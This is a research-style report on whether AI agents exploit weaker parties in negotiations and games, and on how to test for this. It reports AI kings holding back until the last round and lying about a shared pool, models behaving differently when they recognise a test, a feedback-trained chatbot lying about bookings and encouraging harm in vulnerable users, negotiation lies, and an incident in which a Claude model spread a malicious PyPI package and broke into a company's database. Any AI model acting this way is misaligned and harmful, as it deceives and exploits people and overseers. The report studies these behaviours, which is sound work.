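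*MoralReason* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model's moral reasoning on written dilemmas rather than games. Training towards duty-based ethics raised the model's alignment score for that framework on unfamiliar dilemmas by 0.450, to 0.657. Training towards utilitarian ethics also worked, but virtue ethics proved harder. These scores measure which moral framework a model's answers fit, not how the model would treat a weaker partner when it could benefit from exploiting them.

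### Principles in plain language

Written principles can cover situations that no game includes. In 2022 Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI*, which uses such principles to direct a model's training. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* quotes an early principle, which was to choose the most harmless and ethical response. A model can compare two replies against a principle like this and choose the better one, and these choices then replace human ratings as training data.

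In Anthropic's much longer current text, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, because rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. They also warn that training on even a narrow behaviour can have broad effects on how a model understands itself. Tennant and colleagues' results suggest a similar risk, because their welfare-trained models carried a habit from one game into others where it did harm.

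Askell and colleagues divide the parties in a conversation into *principals*, on whose behalf Claude acts, and everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. A person on the other side of a negotiation is not a principal, nor is that person's AI agent. Claude should be "honest and considerate toward the other party" but should not represent that party's interests.

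Claude's duties to other AI agents are more conditional. It should be courteous to them if they are courteous, need not follow their instructions, and may treat them with suspicion if they turn hostile. This mild form of reciprocity might work badly for a weak agent that seems hostile only because it is confused. However, Askell and colleagues add that Claude should bring the same core values to dealing with AI agents as with people in the same roles.

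When an AI agent negotiates for a person, a bad deal harms that person, who may never appear in the conversation. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider the interests of non-principals "where relevant", which seems to cover such a person. But their passage on negotiation doesn't distinguish between a counterpart that can look after itself and one that can't.

OpenAI published a new version of its principles, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec's foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and its other values are honesty, human agency, care and minimising harm. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people a model's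 work affects, and following social and professional norms.

Both companies therefore ask a model to serve one side while also considering others. Anthropic's text is more specific about negotiation, while OpenAI's value of care refers more directly to people's circumstances, which could include their weakness. Neither general commitment settles how hard a model should bargain.

Bargaining with a weaker party is a difficult case because serving the client and considering the other side are both legitimate aims. Examples could help to settle such cases, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers and so teaching little about difficult cases.

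### The client and the other side

Suppose an agent is selling the bicycle from the earlier example. Its client would accept anything above $30, and the buyer, who has a much weaker agent, would pay up to $80. The seller's agent could invent a rival bidder, bluff that its client won't go below $70, or hold out for a high price. An honest agent couldn't invent a bidder, but only a duty to share the gains equally would require it to settle for $55.

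The first argument for full advocacy is that the client has trusted the agent to act for them. An agent that could get $70 but settles for $55 has given a stranger $15 of the client's money. It also usually can't work out the fair price, because it doesn't know the buyer's limit. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that most people and companies would probably choose an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first. If so, a very generous agent would protect few weak parties because few people would use it.

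The weaker agent may also represent the stronger party. Kern (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot*, notes that a car dealership may control which prices it discloses, how it communicates and what conditions it attaches to an offer. A buyer with a more capable agent may still be at a disadvantage. Kern's interviewee runs a company that sells such agents, so he has an interest in the argument, but it is a good one. An agent that made concessions to any weaker agent could cause a poor buyer to overpay a dealership.

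The case for limits is that hard bargaining is easier to defend when each side has a competent advocate, and a wide capability gap removes that defence. The losing side may not complain, since the people with weaker agents in Project Deal did not seem to notice their disadvantage. A client's right to a good price also doesn't justify deceiving someone to get it.

Rules against lying and against knowingly pushing the other side into a deal worse than no deal would cost the client very little, since they would still allow any price from $30 to $80 for the bicycle. These rules seem easier to justify than a duty to split the gains equally, which would make the agent serve both sides. But they would give the weak party little protection against a price of $79.

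### What lawyers may and may not do

Lawyers work under a similar compromise. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, on which US states base their own rules, forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to someone other than the client. The lawyer generally does not have to volunteer facts that would help the other side, with exceptions such as when silence would assist a client's fraud.

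According to the official comment on the rule, people in a negotiation don't ordinarily treat a price estimate, or a statement about what a client would accept in a settlement, as a statement of material fact. A lawyer can therefore often claim that a client won't accept less than $70,000 when the client would take $50,000. The passage on negotiation in *Claude's Constitution* calls for honesty without this exception. An agent that follows the stricter standard can still refuse to reveal its client's limit.

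The lawyers' convention also depends on both sides recognising a bluff. A weak agent might take one literally. The stricter standard would therefore protect weak agents more than strong ones, even though it applies equally to both.

Rule 4.3 comes closer to a special duty towards weaker parties. When lawyers deal with someone who has no lawyer, they must not imply that they are neutral, and they must try to correct any misunderstanding about their role. If that person's interests may conflict with the client's, the only legal advice the lawyers may give is to get a lawyer. A similar rule for AI agents would require an agent to tell a person bargaining alone that it works for the other side. This would warn the person to be careful but would not make them better at bargaining.

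The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had asked law firms how lawyers balance a client's interests against a fair outcome. Anthropic declined to comment. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, adds that the company is studying norms for negotiations between models, including how often an agent should check with its user and how wary it should be of another AI. Anthropic wants agents to be sceptical but not paranoid.

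The company has also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow. This could answer part of the case for full advocacy, because a client who has agreed to the limits in advance can't say the agent broke their trust. It would do less for the counterpart, who doesn't help write the document.

The conflict between helping other participants and serving one's own user has already appeared in practice. 凤凰网 reports that in Project Swap, some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books lower on their users' lists so that every user would get one.

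### Do the texts change how models treat weaker parties?

Askell and colleagues state that the constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that Claude might not always live up to the constitution's ideals. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Neither statement is specifically about the treatment of weaker parties.

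Moral language may not be enough by itself. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, and gave the games an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so reduced their payoffs. But the paper tested moral context in the prompt, and training on a written text might have a stronger effect.

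Most tests of models' ethics would not detect a difference between what a model judges to be right and what it does. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that the papers focused mainly on whether models match human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. A model could correctly answer that it is wrong to exploit a confused buyer and still exploit one while bargaining for a client.

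No published experiment appears to isolate how these texts affect a model's treatment of weaker counterparts. Project Deal and Project Swap compared different models and instructions, so they can't show what the constitution contributed. A test would require training otherwise identical models with and without the passage on other parties, then having each negotiate with strong and weak counterparts. If the passage made a model gentler with both to a similar degree, that would be evidence of general restraint. A larger increase in gentleness toward the weak counterparts would be evidence of special care for them.

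## How to test whether an agent exploits weaker parties

To test for exploitation, an evaluator first chooses a baseline for how well the weaker partner should do. The evaluator then gives the stronger agent a chance to profit by pushing the partner below that baseline. The evaluator repeats the test after changing one feature of the partner, such as its skill, and measures how much the partner loses each time.

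In the bicycle sale, the baseline could be the even split of $55. In the orchard, it could be what the weak agent would pick if it were alone. Zhang and colleagues' exploitation index and Yang and colleagues' disempowerment measure each include a baseline.

A test of restraint only works if the agent is able to exploit the weaker party. A seller that settles for $58 may be restrained, or it may just negotiate badly. The evaluator can check by telling the same model to get the highest price it can. Suppose it then gets $72 (these numbers are invented). Without that instruction, it took (58 − 55)/(72 − 55) = 18% of the extra money above $55 that it was able to take. If it still gets only $58 with the instruction, the test doesn't measure restraint.

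In their simulations of competing agents, Huang and colleagues kept roles, instructions and goals fixed, changed only how the agents interacted, and decided in advance which outcomes would count as harmful. They found that warning agents to behave fairly was often not enough when unfair behaviour still benefited them.

### Which features of the partner to vary

The most obvious feature to vary is the other party's skill, but the results are easy to misread. Suppose a seller gets $60 from a skilled buyer and $70 from an unskilled one. The seller may have pushed harder once it noticed the weakness, or it may have bargained the same way with both while the unskilled buyer gave in sooner. To separate these explanations, the evaluator can script two buyers that make identical offers but have one seem confused, for instance by misreading the price. If the seller asks the confused buyer for more,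 it is responding to apparent weakness.

An evaluator can use two games from economics to vary the weaker party's power to retaliate. In the *dictator game*, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. In the *ultimatum game*, the other player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses both games and explains that researchers consider the dictator game a pure measure of concern for others, because the recipient cannot respond to an unfair split. If an agent offers $45 out of $100 in the ultimatum game but only $10 in the dictator game, it is probably offering the extra $35 to avoid rejection.

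Giving in the dictator game is weaker evidence of care than it looks. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) points out that it may reflect fairness norms or concern for one's self-image as well as altruism. A language model may also have been trained on many descriptions of the game. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) partly addresses these problems by varying the instructions and using several neutral wordings to test whether a model's generosity depends on phrasing.

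A partner can retaliate only if it notices that it has been cheated. Suppose the agent is selling a bicycle with a cracked frame. In one version of the test, the buyer is a mechanic who will inspect the bicycle, and in the other, the buyer knows nothing about bicycles. If the agent tells the mechanic about the crack but not the other buyer, it is honest only when it expects the buyer to find out.

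Testers can distinguish care from reciprocity by varying whether the partner can be useful to the agent later. The agent has no selfish reason to treat a partner well if the partner can't repay a favour, or if the agent knows that the current round is the last. If it treats such a partner as well as one that can repay it, reciprocity alone can't explain its behaviour.

The evaluator can also vary whether anyone appears to be watching. Cecilia Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, distinguishes agents that follow norms to avoid the consequences of breaking them from agents that follow norms without weighing those consequences. To tell them apart, an evaluator could tell the agent in one version that a supervisor will read the conversation, and in another give it good reason to think nobody will. This is the hardest feature to vary convincingly,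 because a model may take any remark about monitoring as a sign that it is being tested.

### Kings who wait for the last round

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) varied power and information in a game adapted from an experiment with people. Four copies of a language model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. A player earns a third of every dollar it takes, and all four players earn a quarter of every dollar left in the pool. The remaining money then doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool is permanently lost.

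In the equal version, all four players choose at the same time how much to take, up to $30 each. In another version, three "peasants" choose first under the same limit, then a "king" sees what they took and can take everything that remains.

Suppose the pool is full and the peasants take nothing. If the king also takes nothing, each player earns $30. If the king takes it all, the king earns $40 and the peasants earn nothing, so the king gains $10 and the peasants lose $90 between them. Taking it all in an early round would also destroy a pool that could pay the king $30 in every later round. A selfish king that plans ahead will therefore hold back until the last round, when it has no future income to protect.

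In the runs that lasted all 12 rounds, kings played by two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, took little at first and then a large share in the last round. GPT-4o's peasants also waited until the last round to take more than a sustainable share. An evaluator who stopped the game after 11 rounds would have seen these kings take only a little.

The kings' written reasoning would not have revealed the difference. Two people labelled samples of it and judged 90% of those from GPT-4o's kings to be concerned with the group's welfare. In one sample, the king argued for leaving the pool alone because this would maximise "future total value for everyone". But a growing pool benefits the king as well as the peasants, so a selfish king could make the same argument.

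Borah also compared the models with 19 human kings, who had taken $18.16 on average. In their first round, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40, close to the human average, and those of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, took $72.60. But the people played only one round, while GPT-4o's kings had a reason to take less because 11 more rounds followed. Using the models' last round would be fairer, since they would also have no later rounds to consider.

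In a further version, the king announced the size of the pool and the peasants saw only the announcement. Across six models, the announcement was false in 108 of 115 rounds, and most of the models usually understated the pool, which encourages peasants to take less. GPT-4o's kings took 48% of what the peasants left, compared with 30% when the peasants could see the pool. But o3's kings took 21%, compared with 42%, although the results varied a lot between runs. An understated pool can help preserve the resource, so the lie alone does not prove exploitation, and an evaluator also has to measure what the peasants lose.

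This version both reduces what the peasants know and gives the king a new way to influence them. Hiding the pool without letting the king announce anything would isolate the effect of the peasants' ignorance.

Borah ruled out two other explanations. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made little difference to the two models tested. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate quiz, so misunderstanding the rules does not explain why its kings emptied the pool within a round or two. But the experiment did not vary skill, because every player in a game was a copy of the same model.

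### What existing benchmarks measure

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced Melting Pot, the best-known benchmark for how agents treat unfamiliar partners, with more than 80 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the current version, which has more than 250 scenarios in over 50 small game worlds, some of which give players unequal roles. Researchers can train their agents in a world for as long as they like, but the agents never meet the test partners during training. The tested agents are the majority in some scenarios and the minority in others.

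Testing agents with partners they did not train with prevents them from doing well merely because they have adapted to one another. Agapiou and colleagues use the tested agents' own average return as the main score. As secondary measures, they suggest the partners' returns and how equally those returns are distributed, since harm to the partners may indicate how the agents would affect people.

The scale makes the main score even less suitable as a measure of good treatment. A score of 0 usually corresponds to an agent that moves at random, and a score of 1 to an "exploiter", a self-interested agent trained on that particular scenario. A high score can therefore mean that the tested agents took almost as much as the exploiter. The exploiter would still be useful in a test of exploitation, because it shows roughly how much a selfish agent could gain.

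A cooking scenario shows why it matters to measure the partners' results too. The random agent scored higher than every trained agent because it stayed out of its skilled partners' way, while the trained agents interfered with them. The main score reflected this only because the tested agents shared in their partners' success. If the agents had benefited from interfering, it would have raised their scores instead.

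The Concordia Contest applied a similar approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2024 contest, which 25 teams entered. The agents' tasks included haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to join a strike, and negotiating an alliance between villages. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale where 1 is the theoretical maximum, and only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Scenarios that required persuasion, or discouraging antisocial behaviour, lowered expected scores by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several participants said that their agents had scored much higher in development than in the final test, which suggests that the agents had adapted too closely to the practice scenarios.

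The contest has two gaps as a test of exploitation. First, every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the code around it. This was fair to teams with little money, but it meant that no agent faced one running on a weaker model. Second, the ranking depended on each agent's own returns. Smith and colleagues designed most of the scenarios so that an agent could do well only by cooperating, and in those scenarios its own return is a reasonable stand-in for cooperation. It would be a bad one wherever a strong agent can profit at a weak agent's expense. One team said that its agent manipulated opponents' reasoning by repeating their statements in altered form, and the agent's own return would not include any losses this caused them.

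Tilli doubts that simulated dilemmas are good evidence of how advanced agents will behave. Simple games differ too much from real situations, and complex ones make it hard to tell cooperation from general reasoning ability. The wording of a game can change a model's choices, and a model that pursues its goals badly may look cooperative by accident.

Tilli therefore proposes testing agents for separate properties, then studying how each property affects the outcome when agents interact. The 27 proposed properties, in five groups, include altruism (helping others at a cost to oneself), accountability (assuming that reputation will matter) and impartiality (not favouring some partners over others for reasons irrelevant to cooperation). Many tasks can measure the same property, so the result depends less on any one game.

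No property on the list specifically covers whether an agent behaves worse as its partner gets weaker. Impariality comes closest, but a partner's weakness is relevant to a self-interested agent because it affects whether the partner can retaliate. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a conference version of the proposal, separates properties that researchers can observe in a single agent from those that appear only in relation to others. The treatment of weaker partners belongs in the second group. Tests of separate properties could help predict exploitation, but researchers would still have to check the prediction by putting strong and weak agents together.

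### Average gains can hide a loss

The choice of statistic can conceal exploitation even when an evaluator records every partner's results. Suppose a strong agent joins four others in an orchard. It finds new trees and shares some of the fruit, but it also takes apples from the weakest agent. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Partner | Apples a day without the strong agent | Apples a day with it | Change |
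|---|---|---|---|
| Most skilled | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Second | 35 | 43 | +8 |
| Third | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| Weakest | 15 | 8 | −7 |
| Average | 30 | 34 | +4 |

The weakest partner loses almost half of its apples. The average still rises by 13% and the median rises from 32.5 to 38, so the strong agent would seem good for its partners by either measure.

The drop in the lowest score from 15 to 8 reveals the problem here, but checking only the lowest score can miss a similar one. Suppose the strong agent instead takes 7 apples from the third partner and gives 3 to the weakest. The lowest score rises from 15 to 18 and the average is still 34, although the third partner's score drops from 30 to 23.

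A measure of equality is no more reliable, because it can fall whether or not anyone has lost. On a common scale where 1 means that everyone has the same amount, equality falls from 0.83 to 0.74 in the table. It would also fall, to 0.79, if the weakest partner had kept all 15 apples while the others gained.

Each partner's change from its own baseline does show this, with the largest loss reported separately. That loss is 7 apples in both versions of the example.

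The largest measured loss tends to overstate harm because some partner will always have had the worst luck. If the strong agent has no real effect on any of 20 partners, and each measured change has a standard error of 5 apples, the unluckiest partner will still appear to lose about 9 apples on average. The evaluator can avoid this bias by deciding in advance which partners count as weak, or by repeating the test with the partner that seemed to lose most.

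Borah's results show how badly equality can mislead in practice. The table gives the total earnings of all four players, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Total earnings with equal power | Total earnings with a king | Equality with a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $1,052 | $953 | 0.96 |
| o3 | $929 | $551 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | $925 | $185 | 0.95 |
| o4-mini | $611 | $54 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $920 | $62 | 0.86 |
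| GPT-4o-mini | $1,032 | $42 | 0.65 |

With GPT-5, earnings under a king were almost perfectly equal, but their total fell by 80%. Three players with equal power had earned a total of about $694, while three peasants could have earned at most $185. The pool ran out early, which left everyone poor. GPT-5's peasants often took more than a sustainable share too, so the king was not solely responsible for their losses.

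### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well because it recognises a test can pass every comparison described here and still exploit weak partners in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. It asked each model to classify 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real record, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest.

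In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. Today's leading models are more advanced than those in the study, so they can probably recognise tests even better.

These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked. When nobody asks, a model may not consider whether it is being tested, or may consider it and behave no differently. Some models do mention being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so rose from 20% to 80% during its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. A model may also notice that it is being tested without mentioning it.

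Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model exploits the weak partner in 2% of test runs, and that it recognises 80% of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those. All the exploitation then comes from the other 20% of runs, where the rate is 2/20 = 10%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, and the temptations are similar, it will exploit weak partners five times as often as it did in the tests.

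Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions have no real consequences. A king that empties the pool may be treating the peasants as pieces in a game, much as a kind person may play ruthlessly at Monopoly.

Comparing how a model treats strong and weak partners partly corrects for the model suspecting a test. If it is equally suspicious in both versions and becomes only somewhat more generous, a difference in treatment can still show up. If it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, the difference disappears. The comparison also fails if the weak partner looks more artificial than the strong one, because the model will then behave best in the version meant to reveal exploitation. It is therefore worth measuring how often the model suspects a test in each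 version.

Li and colleagues recommend reporting measurements of a model's awareness of being tested alongside the results of safety tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, measures how often a model mentions being tested without being asked and how well it can identify a test when asked. Neither measurement is conclusive, since a model could keep its suspicions to itself or answer dishonestly.

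More realistic tests would also help. The institute's study warns that some suspicion of being tested may be unavoidable in high-stakes scenarios, because developers probably don't yet use models for such tasks. But exploitation can be tested in ordinary, low-stakes tasks, such as selling a used bicycle to a confused buyer. An evaluator could take real negotiations, with the participants' permission, and have the model continue from the point where one side's weakness becomes clear.

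Another remedy is to change a model's internal activity directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which this reduced test-aware behaviour and made the model act more as it would in real use. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of the leading commercial models usually lack. The developers of those models could run the same exploitation test with and without the change and publish both results.

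## From simulated partners to real people

Almost every agent described so far trained with simulated partners, because training can take millions of games and people are too slow and expensive to play that many. But people have habits and make mistakes that a designer may not have thought to simulate. An agent that treated its training partners well might misread real people and cooperate badly with them, or find that it can gain by exploiting them.

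### Cooking with strangers

The best-studied example of cooperation is the two-player cooking game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues used it in 2019 to show that agents trained by *self-play*, meaning with copies of themselves, did badly with people. Two copies can settle on private habits, such as always circling the kitchen clockwise, and then a person who walks the other way blocks the agent. In 2021 Strouse, McKee and colleagues got better results by training an agent with many partners, including copies of other agents saved early in training, when they still played badly.

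Such cooks usually trained in the same kitchen where researchers later tested them. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens. They trained six agents by self-play across many computer-generated kitchens and saved copies of each from early, middle and late in training. A new agent then learned to work with all of these copies. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which is hard without anticipating the partner's next move.

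Seventy-three people played a short game with this agent and with each of five others, in random order. This agent scored highest, although it had never trained in the two test kitchens and four of the others had. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

The agent had learned to recognise weak partners. From its internal state, the researchers could estimate how far a simulated partner had got in training, and the estimates improved as a game went on. With people, the estimates loosely matched how much experience of Overcooked they reported. The agent also used this information, for example when it was carrying an onion and had to choose between two pots in a game with a simulated partner. With a skilled partner, it tended to use the nearest pot and rely on the partner to add another onion. With a poorly trained partner, it preferred the pot that needed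 only one more onion, so that at least one soup would get cooked.

Agents still work less well with people than with other programs. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played with agents that had trained alongside a variety of imperfect partners. Scores were generally lower than when agents played with one another, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience of the game.

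Cooperative skill learned in simulation can therefore carry over to people, as it also did when AssistanceZero helped people build houses in Minecraft. This is only weak evidence about exploitation, because both cooks receive the same score and the agent gains nothing by making its partner worse off.

### Strong chess engines with weak partners

The capability gap in Overcooked is fairly small. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young et al., 2024) studied a much larger one in chess. The strong engine was Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero that plays better than any human. The weak engine was Maia, which imitates human players. The experiments mostly used a version of Maia trained on games by Lichess players rated around 1100, who are better than only about 20% of the site's players.

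In the *tag team* format, each side has a strong engine and a weak one. A coin flip before every move determines which engine plays it, and the two can't consult each other. In *hand and brain*, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak engine chooses a move with a piece of that type.

The best move in ordinary chess can be a poor one in a tag team, where a side's strong and weak engines are equally likely to play the next turn. Suppose a brilliant move gives the side an 80% chance of winning if the strong engine plays next, but only 40% if the weak one does. A plainer move gives 72% and 64%. On average, the brilliant move gives a 60% chance of winning and the plainer move gives 68%.

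Hamade and colleagues built three engines that take weak players into account. One searches through possible continuations using Maia's judgement instead of Leela's. Another looks briefly ahead and averages over what the weak engines might do. The third is Leela with further training on games in which it had Maia as a partner. Each led a team against one led by ordinary Leela, and both teams had the same version of Maia as the weak partner. In the results below, a draw counts as half a win:

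| Engine | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela (tag-team version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with Maia's judgement | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Looks briefly ahead | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Leela with further training | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |

All three were better team leaders than Leela, although they lost most of their games against it in ordinary chess. Their weakness does not explain this, since a side that replaced the strong engine with a second Maia scored only 7.5% in tag team.

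The engine that looks briefly ahead gave up a little of its own strength to get better play from its weak partner. In tag team, each of its moves lowered its side's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's moves. But each of its partner's moves lowered that chance by an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the weak engine on Leela's side.

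That gap arose because the engine left its partner in positions that were easy to play and set traps for the weak engine on the other side. Hamade and colleagues tested the two strategies separately. A version that only helped its partner scored 57.0%, and one that only set traps scored 62.5%. They suspect that traps are easier because the opponent moves next, whereas help must still work after the opponent has moved.

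Understanding weak partners may not be enough to make an agent treat them well. The engine used the same knowledge of how weak players go wrong to help one and trap another. It helped its own partner because they won or lost together.

The engines also had trouble with partners they weren't designed for. When Hamade and colleagues replaced the weak partners with a stronger version of Maia, rated 1900, one engine designed for the 1100 version fell to 41.5% in tag team and another to 37.5% in hand and brain. Engines designed for the stronger partner still beat Leela when paired with the weaker one. At least in chess, overestimating the other players seems safer than underestimating them, probably because engines designed for very weak players take risks to set traps, which backfire when a better player avoids them.

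In a harder test, the weak partners were models of 23 individual Lichess players, while the engine that looks briefly ahead used only a generic Maia with a similar rating to predict their moves. Its median score fell from 66.5% to 53.3%, though it still clearly beat Leela with 18 of the 23 partners. The researchers then tried a partner based on Stockfish, a conventional chess program, weakened to play about as well as the 1100 version of Maia. The score dropped to 44% with this partner, which was no weaker than before but made different mistakes.

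All of these partners were programs, and Hamade and colleagues leave tests with human players to future work. People probably play more like Maia than Stockfish, since Maia learned from human games. But if an unfamiliar style can remove the whole benefit even when the partner's strength is familiar, a designer can't assume that an agent will work well with people just because its simulated partners had the right level of skill.

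### Learning which users to manipulate

Unlike a cook or a chess partner, a chatbot trained on its users' ratings is rewarded for pleasing them, and misleading them can be an easy way to do that. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what such a chatbot learns. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the chatbot on those ratings.

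In one setting, the chatbot tried to book something for a user, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them.

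Many real users would not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. The background information about this 2% suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in the vulnerable users. It learned to do this even when the background information didn't mention gullibility.

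The chatbot exploited weak parties by almost any baseline, because it earned reward by leaving vulnerable people worse off than if they had never spoken to it. The Overcooked agent had a similar ability to recognise weakness, but its reward encouraged it to use that ability to get a soup cooked.

Harm this selective is hard to find. Even if the chatbot harmed every vulnerable user, someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

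The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. They mixed in ordinary safety training, up to three quarters of the data, but this did little to stop the harm in the therapy setting. It also improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often worked better, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from making them, which is harder to notice.

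The same problem appeared in larger models from the Gemma 2 family, so it wasn't specific to Llama. But every user was simulated, and the researchers say that repeating the experiment with real people would be expensive and might be unethical. They argue that the danger exists even if only a small minority of real users would reward manipulation. That is a good argument, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour would be.

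A 2024 study by Wen and others, which Williams and colleagues cite, offers some evidence from real people. Training on human ratings led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and programming questions. The stakes were lower than in the therapy setting. The raters were also better protected than users, because a model usually knows nothing about a paid rater and so can't target that person's weaknesses.

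### People bargaining with models

Bargaining experiments measure more directly what a model takes from people. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students negotiated with GPT-5, a leading model from 2025, at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, the students sold a property and negotiated only its price. Across 68 completed deals, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the combined gains. In the earlier bicycle example, a buyer with that share of the $50 gain would pay about $50, instead of the $55 that splits the gain evenly.

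The other exercise was a job offer with seven terms to settle, including salary and start date. GPT-5 had extra software to help it plan and to track what the other side wanted. The students, who had just been coached on this kind of problem, averaged 53.8% of the gains in 40 deals, a lead over GPT-5 small enough to be due to chance.

In the property sale, the students got less than the Nash bargaining solution would have given them, so by that baseline GPT-5 exploited them a little. But both sides were trying to get a good deal, and these students were far from the weakest people a model might meet. The experiment didn't compare skilled and unskilled people, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 takes more from those who bargain badly. People with no training would probably have done worse, and newer models might do better than GPT-5.

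Zhu and colleagues also measured how often models lied when they negotiated with one another. The lie rate was about 11% for Grok 4 and about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 23% in negotiations over several issues but 50% when the only issue was price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over a price relies on claims the other side can't check, such as how urgent a sale is. Models that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a larger share. If models lie as often to people, someone who can't check a seller's claims is at a particular disadvantage.

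Language models may be poor stand-ins for people in training, because they concede too easily. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then had language models play the same games among themselves. In the medium-difficulty version, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gains and GPT-4o achieved 62%, but they bargained quite differently. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and often turned one another down. The models sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and other models usually accepted their offers.

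An agent that learned to bargain only with such models might expect partners to accept almost anything, and would then meet more resistance from people. This is an inference, because people and models never traded with each other in the experiment. Both of the main models tested also date from 2024.

### Real parties taken for simulated ones

An agent may also harm people because it wrongly thinks it is in a simulation and they aren't real. This can happen even though models that recognise a test may behave better than usual.

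In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to it.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model entered a real security company's database using login details leaked by one of them. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

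Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, but later tests cast doubt on it. Researchers edited the evidence shown to the model and re-ran it from points in the record. When the evidence made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual pieces of the original evidence, without the task history, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue.

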